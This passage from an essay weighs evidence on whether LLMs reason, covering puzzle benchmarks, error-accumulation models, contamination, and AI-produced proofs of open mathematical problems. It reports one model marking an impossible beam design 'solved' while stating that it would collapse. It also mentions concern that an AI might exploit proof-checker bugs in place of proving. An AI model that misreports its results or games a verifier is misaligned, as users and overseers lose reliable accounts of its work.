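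An early example is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and it fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five kiwis from the total. Nearly all the models were older ones that had not been trained to produce a chain of thought before answering, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

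### Apple's four puzzles

Apple's researchers turned to reasoning models in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the basic task:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of $N$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs, and the shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves.
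- **Checker Jumping.** Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping but never moving backwards. This takes $(N+1)^2-1$ moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs, this takes 11 moves.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of $N$ blocks into a given order by moving only the top block of a stack.

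The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3. On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight or nine disks. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks.

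As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of room left. Claude nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11, often making an illegal move as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from.

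They also put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened in Checker Jumping. This result looks the worst for affirmers, because following instructions should be much easier than working out a solution.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, concluded that even the latest reasoning models could not reliably reason beyond what they were trained on. Shojaee and colleagues were more careful in places, describing their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

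### Long answers and an impossible river

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, attributes the models' failures to the tests. The first objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, and the models could write at most 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, although there were few trials.

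The output limit is a good objection to a test with 15 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks in a revised version of their paper. It is a poor objection to a test with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. That could explain why an answer stops early, but Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made their first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle at around move 40 or 50. The programs that models wrote to solve the puzzle are also weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have memorised the solution.

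Lawsen's second objection is that the models got zero on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles too, but replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the puzzles with three to five pairs can be solved.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution, because two pairs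 can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. Still, correcting the test changed the River Crossing results a lot and the Tower of Hanoi results only a little.

### Slips that add up

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They expected that as the puzzles got larger, a genuine reasoner would get worse gradually and a pattern matcher would do so abruptly. The models often got worse abruptly, and the researchers concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

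A formula in the same paper makes this inference doubtful. If a system gets each move right with probability $p$, its chance of completing a puzzle of $L$ moves is about $p^L$. Each extra disk roughly doubles $L$. A system that gets one move in 200 wrong would therefore solve about 86% of five-disk towers, 28% of eight-disk towers and 0.6% of ten-disk towers. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it used the right method throughout and its error rate per move stayed the same.

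Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop this explanation. They think that attention lets in a little information from irrelevant tokens at each step, and that these small errors build up until the model writes a wrong token. Because the errors are related to one another, $p^L$ doesn't fit the data well. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

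$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With $r$ at 1/10,000, accuracy is almost 100% at a length of 30, 63% at 100 and about 11% at 300.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi, the disks had random labels, so a memorised list of moves would be useless. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in Apple's tests, and the formula fitted the collapse well. They conclude that the models were making small random errors and that the models' reasoning had not failed.

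This is a plausible account of why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already has the method gains little from being given it again. It doesn't prove that the models used the right method, because Raju and Netrapalli inferred the noise from the accuracy rather than observing it inside the models. Their formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked again once the prompt imposed a single method. They suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, whereas someone with one general method would use it for numbers of any length.

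How much these failures matter depends on the sense of "reasons". In the performance sense, a model that can't reliably finish a long puzzle doesn't reason reliably about long puzzles, whatever the cause. A model can make an occasional mistake and still reason in the process sense, just as most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves.

Some failures seem more serious than slips. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks were in place. A person who lost track would probably notice that the disks weren't where they should be.

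### What has changed since

Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained older models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem and that he would be interested to see the tests revisited. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, so both his claim and the assumption that the newest models would fail as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did still need support.

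*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) ran a related test, with problems set in worlds with altered physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. Five trials are too few to rank the models, but none of the models passed reliably.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two frontier models, Sol and Opus, circuit problems that needed more steps as their depth increased. At a depth of 15, Sol got all ten right and Opus got six. At 127, each got three out of 100. In one deep condition, accuracy rose from 1% without tools to 88% (44 out of 50) with a tool for writing and running code.

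Shojaee and colleagues would not count the success with tools. They compare using tools to using software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. Excluding tools is reasonable for a claim about the network alone, but it would be odd when the claim is about a product that comes with a code tool.

### Competence and performance

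The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge and abilities someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired person may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to LLMs. A model may have an ability but fail to show it because the task also requires something unrelated, because the model cannot do enough computation, or because another process inside it interferes.

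The best-known example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many LLMs used to get wrong. An LLM receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so it can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. The test seems trivial to people because they see the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the LLM's difficulty to a problem with eyesight. Concluding from it that the model can't count would be what Millière and Rathkopf call type-I anthropocentrism, the assumption that failing a test of some ability always shows that the ability is missing.

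An affirmer could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on performance, so we need a way to check. With "strawberry", Ann can put spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model now counts correctly, the tokens were probably the problem. If it still fails, she should be less confident that it can count.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, ran a check of this kind in October. They gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams, some with loads that would make the beam collapse. When asked for a full set of results, Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible designs. In one reply, it stated that the load exceeded the collapse limit, but still gave an impossible result and marked the problem "solved". Yet the model calculated the limit precisely when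 asked for it separately. When asked only whether the beams in a new set of designs could carry their loads, it rejected every impossible design and none of the possible ones.

Opus 5 could tell that a beam would collapse but often didn't use this when filling in a full answer. Someone who denied that the model reasons after looking only at its full answers would have underestimated what it could work out. But an engineer who relied on the word "solved" would still have been misled, and a critic could fairly say that good reasoning includes acting on one's own conclusions.

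### Right answers by shortcuts

Failing a problem can understate a model's ability, just as solving one can overstate it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study by Melanie Mitchell and others at the Santa Fe Institute, used ConceptARC, a set of visual analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Someone who understands this rule can apply it whatever the objects' size, shape or colour.

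The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 and other models for the rule as well as the answer. When the grids were given as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did. Many of these rules were what the researchers call surface-level shortcuts, which fit the examples by relying on an accidental feature. When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, but they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' ability to find the intended rule from text and underestimate it from images.

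The text result is a problem for anyone who infers from high scores that a model has grasped a concept, but there are two reasons for caution. One is that a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer, a difficulty that also affects chains of thought. The other is what Millière and Rathkopf call type-II anthropocentrism, the assumption that when a model does as well as people but in a different way, its way can't be general. An unfamiliar rule should be called a shortcut only if it fails on new cases. For example, a rule that removes the objects with the highest and lowest row numbers is an odd way to describe "top and bottom", but it works for every grid. A rule that removes the red objects, because the top and bottom ones happened to be red in the examples, fails when the colours change.

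### Mistakes that people make

People fail on altered problems too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small LLMs often made the same mistake.

They compare it to LLMs' answers to an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some LLMs still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the *mother* had died. Like the people who answer "two", these models seem to have matched the question to a familiar one too quickly.

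Even experts make such slips. Utsho and colleagues give an example puzzle in which the goal is to measure out 4 litres using jugs of 3 and 5 litres. Their printed solution stops one step early, with 2 litres in the 3-litre jug and 5 in the other. Nobody would conclude from this error that they can't reason about the puzzle.

These comparisons show that an isolated failure is weak evidence against reasoning. The same isn't true of failures that are frequent or that continue after someone points them out. Most people who hear "Moses, not Noah?" see the mistake at once and don't repeat it. If a model kept answering "the mother" after a user had explained that she was dead, that would be much stronger evidence against reasoning.

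### Contamination and novelty

Altered problems are useful mainly because of contamination, where a model's training data contains the test problems or close variants of them. Contamination is different from learning from examples. A student who solves a new integral after practising a hundred others has learned something and would still succeed if the questions changed, while a student who saw the exam paper the night before may only have remembered the answers.

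Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for indirect signs of contamination. Shojaee and colleagues compare results from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better in 2025, which suggests that the problems were easier that year, but models did worse. One explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

It is harder to say how different a new problem has to be. Changing the names in a well-known puzzle may not be enough, because a model could have learned the puzzle as a template. Grzankowski and colleagues call this question murky and say that deniers ought to have an answer. But affirmers need one too, since they also rely on new problems.

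The answer depends on which explanation the test is supposed to rule out. Raju and Netrapalli's random labels are enough to rule out a memorised list of Tower of Hanoi moves, since the list would name the wrong disks. They don't rule out a memorised procedure, but following one correctly in a new case is much of what people do when they reason. Demanding a problem that resembles nothing in the training data would be unfair, because people also do better on logic problems with familiar content. A simple safeguard is to give the altered problem to people who can solve the original. If most of them also fail, the alteration has probably added some other difficulty.

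### From one model to others

A failure is evidence about the model that failed, with the prompt and tools it had. If the model still fails after researchers reword the problem and remove obvious obstacles, that is good evidence that it lacks a general ability to solve problems of that kind. But it may still be able to solve a different kind of problem. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with three actors and their agents is weak evidence about whether it could follow the two conditionals in the flag puzzle.

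To extend the conclusion to all LLMs, we need a reason to think they fail from a common cause. Utsho and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because different models failed on different puzzles and at different levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logical satisfiability puzzles at all six levels, while most of the others began to fail at the third. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube, and only Gemini 3 Pro got past the third level of the jug puzzle. If Raju and Netrapalli are right about attention, transformers do share a weakness, but it is in carrying out long procedures without error.

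Conclusions about later models are even riskier. Opus 5 rejected one of Yang and Wang's 20 impossible beams, but its successor, Opus 5.5, rejected all 20 under the same conditions. Opus 5's failures therefore didn't prove that LLMs can't act on their own calculations.

An improvement like this may not mean that a model has gained a general ability, since developers read about famous failures and can train against them. Millions of people have discussed "strawberry" online, so a model that now answers "three" may have learned only that answer. It would be better to ask how many times "e" appears in a word that hasn't been widely discussed.

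## Do AI proofs of open problems settle the question?

A word that nobody has discussed online is a better test than "strawberry", and an unsolved mathematical problem is better still. In 2026, AI systems settled many questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These results are the strongest evidence affirmers have, but a correct proof supports some claims about reasoning much better than others.

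### Why a new proof is better evidence than an exam score

When a model solves an open problem, it can't have copied the answer from its training data, as it might have on an exam, because no answer was known. For the same reason, no questioner could have given the answer away, as Clever Hans's questioners did.

The bare answer may still be weak evidence, since anyone can guess whether a conjecture is true. A proof is much harder to get right by luck, because every line has to follow from earlier ones and experts can check whether it does. Slips add up here as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, so a writer who gets 95% of single steps right would complete a 100-step proof only about 0.6% of the time. (Real proofs are a little more forgiving, since mathematicians can often repair a faulty step.)

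Someone still has to check an AI proof. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), nine mathematicians discuss one such proof. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

### The unit distance problem

The proof they discuss answers a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

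A grid can do better if you choose a distance that occurs in many directions. From any point, going 18 steps across and 1 up takes you a distance of $\sqrt{325}$, as does going 17 across and 6 up, or 15 across and 10 up. With reflections, 24 points lie at that distance. If you shrink the grid until $\sqrt{325}$ becomes one unit, points well inside it have 24 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four. Larger grids allow better choices, and Erdős showed that they give about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs at distance 1, where $C$ is a constant. The extra exponent, $C/\log\log n$, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

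Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent would shrink to zero for every arrangement, and he offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the proof gives an arrangement with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat the points of a grid as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $i$ is the square root of −1. Erdős's construction stays within this number system and uses more and more primes. The model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and moves through an endless series of larger number systems. In each system, it goes roughly as follows:

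1. The chosen primes break up into many factors. Combining these factors in different ways produces many numbers whose absolute value is exactly 1.
2. The numbers in the system form a lattice, which is like a grid in many dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane.
3. Two of the projected points are one unit apart whenever they differ by one of the numbers from step 1.

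Let $f$ measure the size of the number system. There are at most $B^f$ points and at least about $A^f$ pairs, where $A$ and $B$ don't depend on $f$ and $A$ is larger than $B$. The exponent is therefore at least about $\log A/\log B$, which is more than 1. If $B$ were 10 and $A$ were 11, it would be about 1.04. In Alon and colleagues' simplified proof, the actual gain over 1, $\delta$, is only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but a refinement by coauthor Will Sawin raises it to 0.014.

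### What people contributed and what OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation.

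OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and one of them, Daniel Litt, writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. The nine mathematicians then simplified it. For instance, the model had used several ordinary primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. Thomas Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid" but says that people significantly improved it. Wood points out that the original did not cite closely related earlier work.

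OpenAI published the proof with an abridged chain of thought and its models' success rates on this problem with different amounts of computing. It did not release the model or its training data, or state in its announcement how many other problems in the collection the model failed to solve.

### Hundreds more results

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers completely solve 63% of the 372 and prove special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent,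 as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a Lean proof.

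*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, said in May that he had been relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, not a proof of it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But he bet that AI solutions that were harder to explain away would soon follow, and he was right. Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

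### Mossel's objections

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel had set out a general case against such evidence before any of these results appeared. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that reports of LLMs reasoning their way to new science fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation. He has five main complaints:

- **Hidden training data.** Outsiders can't search the data, so they can't tell whether a discovery is new. Even with access, they might miss an earlier version in another language or formulation.
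- **Changing models.** Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
- **Missing transcripts.** Without the full conversation, nobody can tell how much the scientists supplied in their prompts. One chat may not be enough, since many products carry summaries from one chat to the next.
- **Unreported failures.** Researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts, which makes the models look better than they are.
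- **No comparison without AI.** Nobody knows what the same people could have achieved with the same resources and no model.

Mossel would require researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with an effective tool for searching it, the resulting model, and the full transcript. When they claim that AI made a team more efficient, he also wants a list of the people involved, their effort and the main resources they used. He adds that the difference between novelty and retrieval matters legally because it affects whether companies are using other people's work fairly.

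The unit distance result meets none of the four requirements in full, and the abridged chain of thought only partly meets the last. In October, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results.

Mossel is right that outsiders can't properly test these claims now, but sceptics could easily refute the claim that a model can prove new theorems if the company let them try it on new problems and it kept failing. Mossel's requirements are also stricter than anything people ask of one another. Nobody can search a mathematician's memory or get a transcript of every conversation that led to a theorem. A denier could fairly reply that no mathematician has read as much as an LLM, so hidden sources are a bigger worry with the model.

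### Which objections a checked proof answers

The Riemann proof shows how thorough a machine check can be. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies four things: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day.

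The last point depends on the programs that check the proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small component called the kernel, and that AI models had recently helped people find bugs in it. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hasn't seen one try without being told to. The communities therefore ran several independent checkers, including two with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

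A proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, so none of Mossel's complaints casts doubt on a theorem checked in this way. They concern how the proof came about, and the check helps with only one of them. If a problem has been famous for decades, it is very unlikely that a complete solution was in the training data unnoticed, in any language. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, carried a million-dollar prize. But parts of a proof may have been in the data. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the unit distance model probably used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

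Repeating the discovery of a proof is much harder than rechecking the proof, which anyone can do. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports the nearest thing to a replication of the unit distance result. A system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access and arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution. It took 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. This makes the first success less likely to have been a fluke, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's model could do it again.

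Readers can't tell from a Lean file who had the ideas or how often the model failed. For October, we at least know that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. We also lack a comparison without AI. Wood believes that the right experts, if assembled to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. This matters to the claim that AI speeds up mathematics, but not to whether the model reasoned, because a person who solves a problem has reasoned even if others could have solved it too.

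### Correct results and reasoning systems

Whether a proof is correct depends on its text, not on how it was produced. The claim that the system reasons therefore needs more support than a correct proof, and how much more depends on what "reasons" means.

The performance sense requires a system to solve problems reliably. OpenAI's October papers completely solve about 234 of some 4,000 problems that nobody had solved before. Solving even 6% of such problems is evidence of reliability, because a system that often got single steps wrong would hardly ever finish a long proof. These results therefore make a very strong case for reasoning in the performance sense, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can be trusted to reject an impossible steel beam.

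The process sense concerns the inner steps that produced the text. In a valid proof, line 40 follows from earlier lines, but the computation that produced it may have taken a different route. The chain of thought is closer to what happened, and Arul Shankar, who studied it, found it revealing. The model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly trying to build a counterexample, and when it reached the crucial one, it worked towards the proof "quite methodically". A reasoner might behave that way, but Gowers points out that a lot of further thought may lie behind each written step. The best way to investigate the process sense from outside is to ask what else could have produced the proof.

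### Recombination

A popular rival explanation is that the model only recombined what it had read, which is similar to Kambhampati's view that LLMs retrieve plans and arguments. The case for it is good. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and persistently applying known approaches, and adds that a graduate student who had done so would now be a celebrity. The October results also support it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises his own favourite trick in the solutions to two completely different problems, and he also calls these solutions "deeply creative".

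But it was not obvious how to combine the parts of the unit distance proof. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid uses one larger number system at a time, and that no choice of system gives a better result. That calculation gives no reason to try an infinite series of them. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of using such a series when he looked for a counterexample, but found it "a very scary dynamic" because so many quantities have to be balanced against one another. Someone who says that the model recombined known ideas still has to explain how it chose the right ones and balanced the quantities. Inference is one possible explanation, so recombination is an alternative to reasoning only if it is paired with a different explanation.

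### Search

Perhaps the model tried so many combinations that one was bound to work. Gowers describes a measure of difficulty that helps here. Suppose an expert could find a proof with $k$ bits of hints and would then need time $t$ to fill in the rest. An expert without hints could try every possible sequence, so the difficulty is something like

$$2^k + t$$

With 10 bits of hints there are 1,024 sequences to try, and with 40 bits there are about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed fairly few hints, the first being to look for a counterexample. Trying many approaches could plausibly have replaced those hints, but not $t$, the expert's work of turning a promising approach into a valid argument, which is the part that looks most like reasoning.

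Search could also produce a proof if a program checked every line and the model kept guessing until one passed. That is a serious possibility for systems connected to a proof checker, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's description of the unit distance run, in which the model had no checker and had to detect its own dead ends.

People may also have done some of the selecting by discarding bad proofs and announcing the good one, which would be a strong objection to a single result. But if a non-reasoner had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a valid proof for any given problem, it would solve about four of 4,000 problems with one attempt at each, not 234.

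### Human steering

The unit distance result is strong evidence against the idea that people did the reasoning and the model filled in the details. If OpenAI's account is accurate, people chose the problems and polished the text, and the model did the mathematics. Mossel would rightly want the full transcript to confirm this.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous problem, is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that it took months of work with repeated expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Together, Alpöge and Claude certainly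 reasoned in the performance sense, but it is hard to say how much of that to credit to Claude without the transcripts.

None of the three rival explanations accounts well for the unit distance proof unless it allows that the model may make inferences. Suppose Cara started with odds of 1:4 that such a model reasons in a modest version of the process sense, and now thinks the proof is 20 times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. Her odds should rise to 5:1, a probability of 83%. That doesn't settle the question, and her estimate could fall a lot if someone described a non-reasoning process that writes valid proofs. The proof would barely change the confidence of someone who holds a stricter account of reasoning, such as Boghossian's.

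### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that LLMs could now solve important open problems. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they objected to AI companies using these problems as benchmarks, because they see solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem has usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn them. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts in bulk will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

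The Riemann proof, released two months later, fits this worry well. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but it may take them years to understand why.

The declaration is about what people gain from a proof, so it doesn't give deniers expert testimony that AI solves problems without reasoning. A proof that people don't understand may still have come from reasoning. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before, for example when computers began to assist with proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding central but allows that someone might be happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.

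Researchers could also test a model by asking it where and why the method in its own new proof stops working, before any person has published the answer. Knowing this is a good sign of understanding the method, and a valid proof doesn't require that knowledge. After reading the unit distance proof, Sawin worked out why its method runs into serious obstacles on two related problems, one about how few different distances $n$ points can have and one about unit distances in three dimensions.

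## What follows from knowing, or not knowing, how a network works?

A model can write a proof and explain where the proof's method stops working. Many people would rather decide whether the model reasons by appealing to its network than by judging what it wrote. Those who say it reasons tend to say that nobody knows what happens inside the network, while those who deny it tend to say that engineers know perfectly well. Three of the four usual arguments start from something that nobody knows, and only one starts from a claim about how networks work.

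### "Nobody knows what happens inside"

An affirmer may argue as follows:

- P1. Nobody knows how the model gets from a puzzle to its answer.
- P2. If nobody knows how it does this, it may do it by reasoning.
- C. The model may be reasoning.

The argument establishes only that the model may reason, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million. Anyone who concludes from it that the model does reason is arguing from ignorance.

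Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject P1. They call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend "mysterianism", the idea that people can't understand the human mind, to neural networks. Engineers, they argue, know the structure of these networks because they built them, and also know what the networks are for and which function they are trained to approximate. They add that pendulums and databases can also behave unpredictably, yet experts understand them.

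That list leaves out what Ann and Ben disagree about. Unpredictability isn't the difficulty, since anyone who has a model's weights can recompute its probabilities. But a model that follows the two conditionals in the flag puzzle and one that completes a familiar pattern could have the same architecture, the same purpose and the same target answer. Engineers could know everything on the list without knowing which of the two they had built. So P1 is false if it is about the design of the network, and much closer to the truth if it is about the method that training produced. (Even then "nobody knows" is an exaggeration, because researchers have worked out parts of the method for some tasks.)

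### "Nobody knows how brains reason either"

Another argument tries to silence deniers:

- P1. Nobody knows how human brains reason.
- P2. Nobody may deny that a machine reasons without knowing how brains do it.
- C. Nobody may deny that a machine reasons.

This is an argument from ignorance, and P2 is false. People who know no neuroscience can tell that a talking doll doesn't reason. It would also be odd to apply P2 only to deniers. If people need a theory of the brain to say that a machine doesn't reason, they presumably need one to say that it does.

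The argument has some force against deniers who rely on a contrast with people. If Ben says that people follow an argument whereas the model only completes a pattern, he is making a claim about people as well as the model. The contrast fails if brains follow arguments by completing patterns, and Ben can't rule that out just by describing the model.

### "Nobody knows, so nobody may say that it reasons"

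Deniers can use the same lack of knowledge against affirmers:

- P1. Nobody knows how the model gets to its answers.
- P2. Nobody is entitled to say that a system reasons without knowing how it gets to its answers.
- C. Nobody is entitled to say that the model reasons.

The conclusion is about what people may say, so it supports agnosticism at most. Anyone who concludes from it that the model does not reason is arguing from ignorance. P2 is also too strict. In the performance sense, a tester needs only the model's answers. Even in the process sense, people credited one another with reasoning for thousands of years before they knew about neurons.

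Shanahan defends a milder view. He has no objection to remarks like "My phone thinks we're in the car park", because everybody takes them as shorthand. But he thinks people easily forget that they are using shorthand when they talk about LLMs, so they should pay careful attention to how the models work before describing them in human terms. This advice is sensible, and people can follow it without knowing everything about a model.

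Some people who deny that a model reasons say both that nobody knows how it works and that we know exactly how it works. They can resolve the apparent contradiction by explaining that we know what developers trained the model to do but not what method it learned. Their case against reasoning then has to rest on the training alone.

### "It only predicts tokens"

The remaining argument has a positive premise about what reasoning excludes:

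- P1. An LLM works by predicting tokens.
- P2. Nothing that works by predicting tokens reasons.
- C. An LLM does not reason.

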